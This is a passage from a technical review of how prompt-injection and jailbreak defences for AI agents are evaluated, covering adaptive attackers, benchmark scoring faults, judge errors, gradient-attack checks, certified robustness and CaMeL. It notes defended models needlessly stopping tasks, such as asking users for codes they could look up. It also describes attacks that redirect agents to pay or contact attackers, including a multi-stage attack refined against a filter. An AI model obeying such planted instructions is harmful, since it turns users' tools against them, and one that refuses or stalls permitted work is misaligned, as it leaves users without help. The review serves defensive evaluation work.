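Making an adaptive test easy to repeat can turn it back into a static one. Ma and colleagues have released the AutoDojo program along with a library of the texts it produced. The library does not adapt to each new defence as the program does, so a developer who tests only with the library is running another static test.

### Training against adaptive attackers

Developers can also use an adaptive attacker to produce training data, much as in adversarial training for image models. It is less clear whether language models benefit as much, because an automatic attacker may explore only a few of the many ways to word an attack.

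Ma and colleagues expect that training a filter on AutoDojo's output would make it resist more varied attacks, but that AutoDojo could then find new ones if run again. They did not test this. He and colleagues ran such a test with a different attacker, RL-Hammer, which learns by reinforcement. They trained Qwen3-4B on fixed attacks and RL-Hammer's successful attacks, then tested it on attacks not used in training.

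| Training of Qwen3-4B | Benign utility | New fixed attacks | New search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence training | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| On fixed attacks and RL-Hammer's output | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| The same, with reasoning about the user's task | 54.6% | 4.2% | 27.5% |
| RETA, the full method | 60.8% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

He and colleagues describe the second row as a failure to improve robustness against new attacks. This is correct for one family of fixed attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. But the average success rate over five new families fell by almost 14 points, and the search attack also became less successful. The model seems to have partly overfitted, keeping some protection against new attacks while losing 12 points of benign utility.

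They trace the overfitting to RL-Hammer's training, which rewards only success. Once RL-Hammer finds an approach that works, it mostly produces variations on it, and in this experiment its attacks clustered around two templates. RETA adds a reward for attacks whose strategy differs from earlier ones. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained a new defender on the attacks from each of five successive phases. Without the diversity reward, the success rate of a new attack rose from 20% against the first defender to 25% against the last. With the reward, the rate fell from 50% to 20%, so the defenders clearly improved, but they started from a much worse position and finished only five points ahead.

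RETA also trains the model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request. The table suggests that this check matters at least as much as the choice of training attacks. With the same attack data, adding such reasoning reduced the success rate of new fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. The user's request is a better basis for the decision than the wording of the data because the attacker cannot change the request.

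Six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA an average of 2.9% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. These are the lowest rates in the comparison, but they are based on 40 cases per model. The search attack's 7.5% is three successes in 40 cases, which is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%. All six attacks are general procedures that adapt through feedback, and none was designed to target RETA's reasoning step, which has a known weakness. In some of the failures that He and colleagues inspected, the model correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out.

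## How success and usefulness are scored

The attack success rates in the last two sections depend on rules for deciding when an attack has worked. For an image classifier the rule is simple, because a label is either right or wrong. For an agent, the evaluator must decide whether the attacker achieved their goal and whether the user still got what they asked for. Faults in these rules can make a defence look better or worse than it is, however strong the attacks are.

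### Three measures

Let $U$ be a benchmark's user tasks and $P$ its attacked cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. Evaluators of agents commonly report three shares:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{benign utility}&=\frac{\text{tasks in }U\text{ completed with no attack}}{|U|}\\[4pt]
\text{utility under attack}&=\frac{\text{cases in }P\text{ where the agent completes the user's task}}{|P|}\\[4pt]
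\text{attack success rate}&=\frac{\text{cases in }P\text{ where the attacker's goal is met}}{|P|}
\end{aligned}
$$

The last two can add up to more than 100%, because an agent can pay the user's bill and also send money to the attacker.

A defence that discards everything the agent's tools return would have an attack success rate of 0% and top any ranking by that measure, but it would stop the agent from doing almost any work. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a defence that comes close to this. They added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks that require tools, and protected a GPT-4o agent with ProtectAI's prompt classifier. The classifier reduced the attack success rate from 56.1% to 0%, but it also reduced benign utility from 51.7% to 6.9%.

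Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. Suppose a share $q$ of tasks carries an attack, and one successful attack does as much harm as $c$ completed tasks do good. The agent's value per task is then

$$
(1-q)\cdot\text{benign utility}+q\cdot\text{utility under attack}-q\,c\cdot\text{attack success rate}.
$$

On the τ-bench figures, if 1% of tasks carry an attack, the classifier is worth using only when a successful attack cancels out the value of at least about 80 completed tasks. If 10% do, the threshold is about 8. Ranking defences by attack success rate alone gives no weight to completed tasks, which amounts to treating $c$, the number of completed tasks whose value one successful attack cancels out, as infinite.

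### A simple filter on four benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested how well a simple defence performs on public benchmarks. Their Sanitizer is a language model that reads the user's request and each tool result before the result reaches the agent. It removes any text meant to make the agent do something unrelated to the request and passes on the rest in the same format. It needs no training, and its instructions are the same for every benchmark. The table gives results for GPT-4o, with the undefended figure first in each cell.

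| Benchmark | Attack success rate | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% → 0.0% | 83.0% → 74.1% | 50.0% → 69.2% |
| τ-bench | 56.1% → 0.0% | 51.7% → 59.1% | 47.4% → 63.9% |
| InjecAgent | 8.3% → 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 67.5% → 16.3% | 72.8% → 64.3% | 68.8% → 63.4% |

They also tried a second filter, which removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to its tools. Adding it to the Sanitizer on AgentDojo lowered utility without improving security, because the Sanitizer had already stopped every attack.

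The Sanitizer's effect on benign utility is less certain than its effect on attacks. In the detailed AgentDojo results, its benign utility is 67.7% instead of 74.1%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that it never mistook harmless text for an attack, but they also describe two tasks that failed because it deleted harmless content, such as a bank account number. Those two examples use a different wording of the Sanitizer's instructions, which may explain the conflict. The rise in benign utility on τ-bench is unexplained, since there were no attacks for the Sanitizer to remove.

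Near-zero attack success on AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent could mean that the filter is excellent or that the benchmarks are easy. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined the second possibility and found faults in how these benchmarks score both attacks and usefulness.

### AgentDojo: missing data and strict checks

Some of AgentDojo's planted instructions replaced information that the agent needed. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has overwritten the items, the amount and the account number, so no agent can pay it, whether or not it obeys the attacker. This fault favours defences that discard a whole document when they find something suspicious in it, because discarding such a document loses no useful information.

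Other tasks used checks that were too strict. In one, the user asks the agent to send a summary of an article to a colleague, Alice, and the benchmark counts the task as complete only if Alice's inbox has grown by exactly one message. If the agent sends the summary and then also sends Alice the attacker's link, the user's task counts as a failure. The attack success rate already records such side effects, so counting them again under utility credits a defence twice for stopping the same attack.

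Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the planted text so that it no longer replaced important data, and rewrote the checks to test the content of the agent's actions. For undefended GPT-4o, utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 34%. These figures are for a different AgentDojo attack from the one in the first table. The repairs helped some defences more than others.

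| Defence | Attack success rate, repaired | Utility under attack, original | Utility under attack, repaired | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 60.9% | 72.2% | 11.3 points |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 22.4% | 69.9% | 79.9% | 10.0 points |
| Spotlighting | 18.9% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 9.0 points |
| ProtectAI | 15.5% | 32.0% | 39.7% | 7.6 points |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 4.6 points |

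The more attacks a defence stopped, the less it gained from the repairs, as we would expect if the old utility score partly repeated the attack success rate. The Sanitizer's lead over no defence in utility under attack shrank from 7.1 points to 0.4. It still stopped nearly all of the attacks, but the claim that it also made the agent more useful depended mostly on the faulty scoring.

The overall scores also depend on how the results are averaged. They give AgentDojo's four settings equal weight, although the version used here has 560 cases in the office setting and only 105 on Slack. Attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded 11.6% of the time in the office setting and 60.6% of the time on Slack. Averaging the four settings gives an overall rate of 34%, while averaging all 949 cases gives about 23%. Averaging by setting favours defences that do well on Slack, because each Slack case counts more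 than five times as much as an office case.

### Agent Security Bench: tools the agent did not choose

In Agent Security Bench, an agent splits the user's request into at least two steps and chooses tools for each. An attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool. But the benchmark adds that tool to every step, even when the agent has not chosen it. In one example, a financial agent plans to use a market-data tool and a portfolio tool, and the benchmark adds a fraudulent loan tool to both steps.

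Bhagwatkar and colleagues left the attacker's tools available but let the agent choose its own tools. With this repair, GPT-4o's attack success rate without a defence fell to 9.25%. They give the original rate as 73.58% in their summary table and about 70% in the text, but their detailed results list 73.58% for a prompting defence and 67.5% for no defence. Measured from 67.5%, the rate fell by a factor of about seven.

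Their conclusion that most of the original successes came from the benchmark's interference, and not from any weakness in the agent, seems too strong. With the tools still forced on the agent, the Sanitizer reduced the success rate from 67.5% to 16.3% by cleaning the text that the agent read, so most of the successes seem to have needed both the planted text and the forced tool. Forcing tools on the agent favours defences that restrict it to the tools its user's request requires, because they can reject the forced tool, whereas a text filter can remove only the attacker's instructions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the Sanitizer's remaining 16.3% to attacker's tools whose output looks harmless, so the filter lets it through, while the benchmark counts any call to such a tool as a successful attack.

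The repair had much less effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose attack success rate without a defence fell only from 62.6% to 52.9%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues observed that this model sometimes calls every available tool at every step. If it does so here, the repaired benchmark may still be counting indiscriminate tool calls as successful attacks.

Calling every tool also earned Llama a benign utility of 100%. The benchmark checks only whether the agent called certain tools, in any order, and the tools return the same fixed answers whatever the agent asks them. This favours crude filters. A filter that blanked out every tool result could keep a high utility score as long as the agent went on calling the expected tools. (Bhagwatkar and colleagues also write that calling an attacker's tool sets the utility score to zero. Their own tables can't follow that rule, since they give undefended Llama a 62.6%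 attack success rate and 96.4% utility in the same test.)

### InjecAgent: no measure of usefulness

InjecAgent replays prepared tool results and reports only the attack success rate, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score. On its "enhanced" attacks, which add an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions, ProtectAI's classifier and the Sanitizer both reduced GPT-4o's rate to 0.0%. The classifier also made GPT-4o nearly useless on τ-bench, but a developer could not tell this from the InjecAgent results.

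The benchmark also makes it hard to compare defences on some models. The enhanced attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time against undefended GPT-4o, compared with 93.0% against Llama 3.3 70B. On GPT-4o they succeeded less often than the plain attacks, perhaps because newer models have learned to resist attacks with such obvious wording.

Some of the attacks are hard to tell from ordinary data. In one case, the user asks the agent to read an email, and the reply asks it to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain junctions. The Sanitizer sometimes let such requests through because they might have been legitimate. Counting every such request as an attack favours defences that delete all instructions over those that try to judge which instructions belong to the user's task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using InjecAgent or the scores of Agent Security Bench in future security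 evaluations, and recommend their repaired version of AgentDojo.

### A stronger attack on the same filter

Even with better scoring, the Sanitizer still stopped almost all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore built a three-stage attack that moves to the next stage only when the previous one fails. The first stage uses an existing AgentDojo attack. The second uses seven templates that disguise the planted instruction as routine information. In the third, a language model with information about the defence revises the attack up to ten times, using feedback from the defence and examples of earlier successes and failures.

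They ran it on AgentDojo's Slack cases against the Sanitizer and PromptArmor, another defence that uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions.

| Defence | First stage | Added by second | Added by third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

(The paper describes the stage figures as numbers of attacks but the total as a rate. If all of them are counts out of 105 cases, the Sanitizer's total is 29%.)

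The two defences looked almost equally good under the fixed attack, with a gap of 8 points, but the full attack widened the gap to more than 45. The Sanitizer is clearly better here, but its "perfect security" on public benchmarks applies only to the attacks those benchmarks supply. AgentDojo's fixed attacks worked best on undefended GPT-4o in the Slack setting, so 30% may be higher than the rate across all four settings.

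### Errors by automatic judges

A program can check whether an agent sent money to the wrong account, but scoring a jailbreak test requires deciding whether the model's response is harmful. Researchers usually leave this decision to an automatic judge, which may be a classifier trained for the purpose or a general chat model with grading instructions.

A judge's precision is the share of the responses it flags that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 responses that people had already labelled for HarmBench, a standard jailbreak benchmark. The last column shows the attack success rate that each judge would have reported for these responses, which is determined by its precision and recall.

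| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human labellers | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, a chat model | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A researcher who used the last judge could have reported that a model was nearly secure when almost half of its responses were harmful. The judges are small chat models, and Gao did not tune their grading instructions, so larger judges may do much better.

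Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. For the trained classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure, but it makes the chat models' results slightly worse because it does nothing about the harm they miss. The correction can also fail when a defence works well. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. Suppose a defence reduces the true success rate from 45% to 5% and the judge's error rates stay the same. The judge would then report

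$$
0.974\times 5\%+0.16\times 95\%\approx 20\%.
$$

Multiplying by the old precision gives about 17%, more than three times the true rate. Precision has fallen to about 24%, so most of the flagged responses are now false alarms. A judge that flags too much therefore understates a strong defence's advantage over a weak one. In practice the error may be smaller, since a well-defended model may mostly give plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

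False alarms distort results more when the attacker can make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of 1,000 harmless responses. With 1,000 attempts per request, a model that never gave a harmful answer could be scored as jailbroken on most requests.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found signs of this effect in real attacks. One judge flagged responses from four open models as harmful. When people labelled 6,642 of those responses, they found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

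They then tested four other judges on a set of these responses that was half harmful and half harmless. The judges were right only slightly more than half the time. This result probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use, because the first judge had already rated every response in the collection harmful, and the obvious refusals were gone. People also didn't label any of the responses that the first judge had rated safe, so the study can't show how many harmful responses it missed. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer on some requests.

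Scoring that misses harmful output favours defences that change how a model writes. Schwinn and colleagues suggest Circuit Breakers as a possible case, though they did not test this. It trains a model to produce garbled text in response to harmful requests, and such text may be difficult for judges to classify. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the researchers checked by hand the attacks that had been scored as successful. This keeps false alarms from counting against a defence, but it does not find successes that the scoring missed.

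Schwinn and colleagues also propose a benchmark limited to the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate. Judges averaged 70% accuracy on these, compared with 57% or 53% on the full set (the paper gives both figures). Scores on this benchmark would be more reliable, but if judges are less accurate on subtler requests, such as those for propaganda, the selection could favour defences that recognise only blatant harm over those that also handle subtler cases.

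### Scores that follow general ability

A robustness score can also change because the underlying model is more or less capable, even if its defences stay the same. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in general ability as progress in safety. For many language models, it combines each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, then calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the models' results on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means that both put the models in exactly the same order.

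The correlation was 81.5% for ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool the models of several years earlier. It was 65.5% for AdvGLUE, which adds typing errors, paraphrases and other alterations to ordinary language tests. For comparison, two different tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%. Three sets of jailbreak prompts had correlations between −28.4% and −42.8%, so more capable models tended to be slightly easier to jailbreak.

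Scoring probably helps explain why adversarial tests like ANLI measure ability more than jailbreak tests do. A model needs ability to answer an ANLI question correctly, but it can pass a jailbreak test by refusing. Tests like ANLI therefore favour any defence built on a newer or larger model, unless its developers compare it with the same model without the defence. Ren and colleagues suggest a different reason, that fixed adversarial tests are more likely than dynamic ones to measure ability. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their jailbreak tests also reused prompts prepared in advance.

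With agents, the bias can be in the opposite direction, because an attack succeeds only if the agent carries it out. On the original AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 38.4% of the time against undefended Qwen3 32B, but only 21.0% against the smaller Qwen3 8B. The smaller model also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 42.7% compared with 53.8%. It may have resisted some injected instructions, but it probably also tried to follow others and failed. Ma and colleagues left the office setting out of their AutoDojo tests for a similar reason.

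This kind of scoring favours defences that damage the model, like the early version of Meta-SecAlign that returned empty replies to legitimate requests. Measuring benign utility reveals the damage only if the user tasks need the same skills as the attacker's tasks. Evaluators can check more directly by having the user openly request the attacker's task. If the agent cannot complete it, its failure under attack is not evidence of resistance.

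## Telling a robust defence from a failed attack

When an attack rarely succeeds, either the defence is strong or the attack is not working properly. Evaluators can't tell which from the success rate alone, so they need separate evidence about the attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof. An error in a proof is good reason not to rely on it, even if the theorem later turns out to be true. They argue that a critic of a defence should likewise only have to show that the attack used to test it was faulty, without having to break the defence.

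### Results that cannot be right

Carlini and colleagues recommend checks based on relationships that must hold if the attacks work well.

One check is to raise the perturbation limit, which should never increase the model's accuracy, because every change of at most 4/255 is also a change of at most 8/255. If a model scores 50% at 4/255 and 55% at 8/255 on the same pictures, the attack at the higher limit must have missed some of the adversarial examples found at the lower one. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class, so an attack that doesn't always succeed is faulty. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise plotting accuracy against the limit until accuracy reaches zero.

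White-box access should not make an attacker less successful, because the attacker can ignore the extra information and run any black-box attack. A black-box attack that does better than the white-box attacks is therefore a sign of gradient masking, and AutoAttack issues a warning when this happens with Square Attack, its black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues compare the attacks image by image, since two attacks can have the same average success rate but succeed on different images.

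Other checks test whether the attack was strong enough. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the original attack stopped too early. Evaluators can also try 10,000 or more random changes to each picture, and these should succeed less often than a white-box attack. For a defence that uses randomness, they can fix the random choices, make sure the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness.

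A failed check shows that something is wrong with the attack, but not how far the defence's score will fall once someone fixes it. Passing is also weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every item on their checklist.

Some of this reasoning also applies to language models. AutoDojo's success rate fell when it received more feedback, which revealed a weakness in its search. For text attacks, having the user openly request the attacker's task is close to an unlimited perturbation, though not an exact equivalent. An agent that fails even then can't do the task, so its failure to do it under attack isn't evidence of robustness.

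### Six indicators of attack failure

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues automated this kind of checking for gradient attacks. Their program looks for six problems while the attack runs.

| Problem | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | Replace the faulty component in the backward pass (BPDA) |
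| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the picture | Average over random draws or nearby points |
| Discarded success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that fails | Return the best picture found |
| Stopped too early | The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a larger step size |
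| Attack on the wrong model | The picture fools a simplified substitute but not the full defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different loss |

The first four repairs are fairly mechanical, while the last two require someone to understand the defence. The discarded successes came from a programming mistake that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

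They tested the program on several defences whose evaluations were known to be faulty, including a k-WTA network that had scored 67% in a repeat of its original evaluation. The loss was unstable around all ten pictures they examined. For 23% of the 100 test pictures, the attack had found an adversarial example and discarded it, so correcting this alone would have reduced the score to about 44%. The attack had stopped too early on 11% of pictures, and an unlimited attack failed on four out of ten. Averaging over 2,000 nearby points, keeping the best picture and running more steps reduced accuracy to 9%.

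Two of the warnings remained after these repairs, which suggested that a better attack could lower the score further. Tramèr and colleagues had already found such an attack for similar networks.

The warning about a stuck search may be too sensitive. Pintor and colleagues applied it to six more defences and called all six evaluations unreliable. For five of them, the unlimited attack failed on only two to five pictures out of ten. One of these five, a network trained with additional unlabelled images, came first in AutoAttack's original comparison. An attack can get stuck far from the original picture and still search effectively within 8/255 of it, and Pintor and colleagues did not show that a repaired attack would lower the five defences' scores. There is more reason to doubt the sixth defence, because it scored 90% and the unlimited attack failed on all ten pictures.

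### Planting adversarial examples

Carlini and colleagues had also suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. Zimmermann and colleagues developed this into a test that adds a known weakness to the defence under evaluation:

1. Take a test picture and create random variations of it, some well within the perturbation limit and some exactly at the limit.
2. Keep the defended network except for its last layer. Train a new last layer to give one label to the original and the inner variations, and another label to the variations at the limit.
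3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, and skip the picture if it doesn't. Every variation at the limit is now a known adversarial example.
4. Run the attack from the original evaluation and record whether it finds any permitted picture with the second label.

The test plants adversarial examples for the attack to find. It leaves most of the defence in place, including any component that obstructs gradients, so an attack that cannot find the planted examples probably misses natural ones too. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. A random search with about the same number of tries shows whether the task is too easy.

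Attacks from eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. One of these attacks, from an evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues, found the planted examples only 4% of the time because a coding error let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After correcting the error and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75, Zimmermann and colleagues found the planted examples every time, and the original defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

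A defence that includes a detector needs two versions of the test. In the ordinary version, the detector accepts the planted examples. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything, so in the inverted version the attack must find examples that the detector rejects. One evaluation scored 26% and 63% on the two versions because its attack targeted only the classifier. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

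The two attacks that passed also came from faulty evaluations. In one, the developers had set the attack to move away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected a misclassification. The test could not detect this because its modified classifier always labels the original picture correctly. In the other, random search succeeded over 75% of the time, so the task was too easy to be informative.

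Evaluators can make the test harder by training the new layer on more inner variations or by moving its boundary closer to the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a very hard version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. This gives developers a lot of freedom to adjust the test until they pass. They should therefore also publish the success rate of random search, since a pass means little if random search does almost as well as the attack.

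### Ranking the attacks

Even a good attack can fail if it is poorly implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ranked 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

AttackBench records the smallest change with which each attack fools the classifier, and combines the best results for each picture into an ideal attack. It then plots accuracy against the perturbation limit for each attack and for the ideal one. An attack's score on a model is

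$$
\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^*},
$$

where $\rho$ is accuracy on unaltered pictures, $\varepsilon_0$ is the limit at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the curves of the tested and ideal attacks up to that limit. If $\rho=0.9$, $\varepsilon_0=10$, $A=4.5$ and $A^*=3$, the score is $4.5/6$, or 75%. The final ranking averages the scores over several models.

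Two versions of the same attack can get very different scores. For $L_1$ changes on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in a library called ART scored 26%. The ART version started the search from five random points instead of one and used up its budget before trying smaller changes. For $L_\infty$ changes on ImageNet, however, the original code scored 39.1%, while a version in another library, with a different default loss, scored 97%. A developer who used the weaker version could overestimate a defence even if the evaluation was well designed. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warned against using ready-made attack code without checking it, and described a public leaderboard that ranks new attacks as researchers submit them.

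The "ideal" attack is only the best combination of the attacks tested, so an attack can score near 100% and still miss many failures. If a new defence blocks every attack in the collection, AttackBench cannot show whether a different attack would succeed. It can help evaluators choose an initial attack, but they still have to adapt that attack to the defence.

### A failed search that its researchers did not count

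Attacks on language models have no such ranking across many programs, and they can fail even when the code has no errors. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *RAISED* when they tested a defence against prompt injection.

RAISED trains a model to behave as if the planted instructions were not there. A frozen copy of the model invents tasks with simulated tools, solves them and writes attacks to insert into the tools' output. For each word or word fragment $i$ in a solution, the frozen copy's probabilities $q_i$ for what comes next are the training target. The trained copy, with parameters $\theta$, minimises

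$$
\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i')\big),
$$

where $h_i'$ is the preceding text, with or without an attack, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Many of the invented tasks require the model to act on legitimate guidance from a tool. Dhouib and colleagues included these because other trained defences sometimes stopped before finishing a task. For example, a defended model asked the user for a verification code that it could have looked up itself.

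The table gives results for Gemma-4-12B under fixed attacks. SecAlign++ is the training method behind Meta-SecAlign.

| Defence | AgentDojo, benign utility | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDyn, benign utility | AgentDyn, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, an adaptive attack that learns from a reward for successful attempts. In most combinations of model and defence, the reward never rose above zero, so PISmith had no signal to learn from. They did not count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness and claimed only that RAISED resists attacks written independently of the defended model.

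Their caution is justified, because Meta-SecAlign had also done well against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and then failed almost completely against the search in *The Attacker Moves Second*. A conference that required only an adaptive test would have rewarded Dhouib and colleagues for reporting PISmith's failure as a success rate near zero. Evaluators could learn more by following Carlini and colleagues' advice on random defences. They could start with a partly trained version of RAISED that PISmith can still beat, then continue the training in small steps, using the successful attacks at each step as starting points for the next.

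### Certified robustness

A proof can provide a lower bound on robust accuracy that does not depend on any attack. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier provably labels correctly under every permitted change. For the same classifier, pictures and limit,

$$
\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{measured robust accuracy}.
$$

Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and certified accuracy gives a lower bound. The two bounds nearly met for the provably robust MNIST model on which Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack, but they are usually much further apart. Certified accuracy may be low because the classifier is weak or because the proof method is weak, so choosing defences by this score can favour those that are easy to prove robust over those that are hard to fool.

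Randomised smoothing returns the most common label among many noisy copies of a picture. Suppose the noise on each colour value has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the winning label would receive a share $p$ of the votes over all possible noise. If an attacker changes the picture by an $L_2$ distance of $r$, the noisy copies of the old and new pictures still overlap heavily. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the label keeps a share of at least

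$$
\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),
$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The label cannot change while this share is above one half, so the picture is safe up to $r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

If $\sigma=0.25$, with colour values from 0 to 1, and 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, then $p$ is at least about 87% with 99.9% confidence, and the safe distance is about $0.25\times1.11\approx0.28$. On a CIFAR-10 picture, this covers a change of about 71/255 to one colour value or about 1.3/255 to all of them. If all 1,000 copies agree, the safe distance is only about 0.62. A change of 8/255 to every value has an $L_2$ size of about 1.7, and certifying that distance with this amount of noise would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label. More noise gives a larger safe distance for the same $p$, but it makes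 the picture harder to recognise and so lowers ordinary accuracy.

The guarantee covers only the changes that the threat model permits. A proof about small $L_2$ changes does not cover a rotated picture or a large sticker. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if a permitted change alters what a person would see. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs cover particular pictures and do not guarantee robustness on new ones, but these researchers still prefer proofs to attack-based evaluation where proofs are possible. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that certified defences had not yet reached the robustness of adversarial training.

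### CaMeL's guarantee by design

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, protects agents by limiting what planted text can affect. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task. A second model reads untrusted data but cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call.

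Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. The planning model writes a program that reads the file, has the second model extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment. An instruction in the file to email the user's contacts to a stranger cannot add that step, however it is worded, because the planning model has already written the program.

The attacker can still put a false account number in the bill. The interpreter records that the number came from an untrusted file, but the policy must determine whether the agent may pay it. A policy that forbids such payments also blocks legitimate bills, one that allows them lets the attacker collect the money, and one that requires the user's approval relies on the user to notice the false number. CaMeL's guarantee therefore covers only the harm that its policy rules out, and only if the interpreter enforces the policy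 correctly. The second model's answers can still be wrong, so a planted review could distort a summary.

Findings differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance, but in the AutoDojo tests it reduced GPT-4o-mini's benign utility by 40 points. The information given to the planning model may explain part of the difference. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, points out that the planning model must write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of that output. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions do not specify the output format. The researchers had to add it to get reasonable utility, as CaMeL's original developers had done, and they consider this a modest one-time task for each set of tools.

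Better descriptions cannot help with every request. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the planning model cannot write the steps without the list's contents. Letting those contents determine the steps would remove the separation the guarantee depends on. CaMeL will therefore appear to lose less usefulness on a benchmark with few such requests than on one with many.

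## Separating the effect of the test from the effect of the defence

When two papers report different results for the same defence, as they do for CaMeL's effect on usefulness, it is hard to tell why if their tests differ in several ways. A crossed design makes the reason easier to find because evaluators run every defence under every protocol, changing one part of the protocol at a time, such as the attack, the budget or the scoring rule.

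### Defence, protocol and interaction

Let $Y_{ij}$ be the attack success rate against defence $i$ under protocol $j$. A crossed design lets evaluators split each rate into four terms:

$$
Y_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_{ij}.
$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the rates. The defence effect $\alpha_i$ is the defence's mean minus $\mu$, and the protocol effect $\beta_j$ is the protocol's mean minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma_{ij}$ is what remains of each rate after subtracting these three terms. The table applies this decomposition to two defences from the AutoDojo tests on GPT-4o-mini.

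| | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 14.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean | 1.3% | 17.2% | 9.25% |

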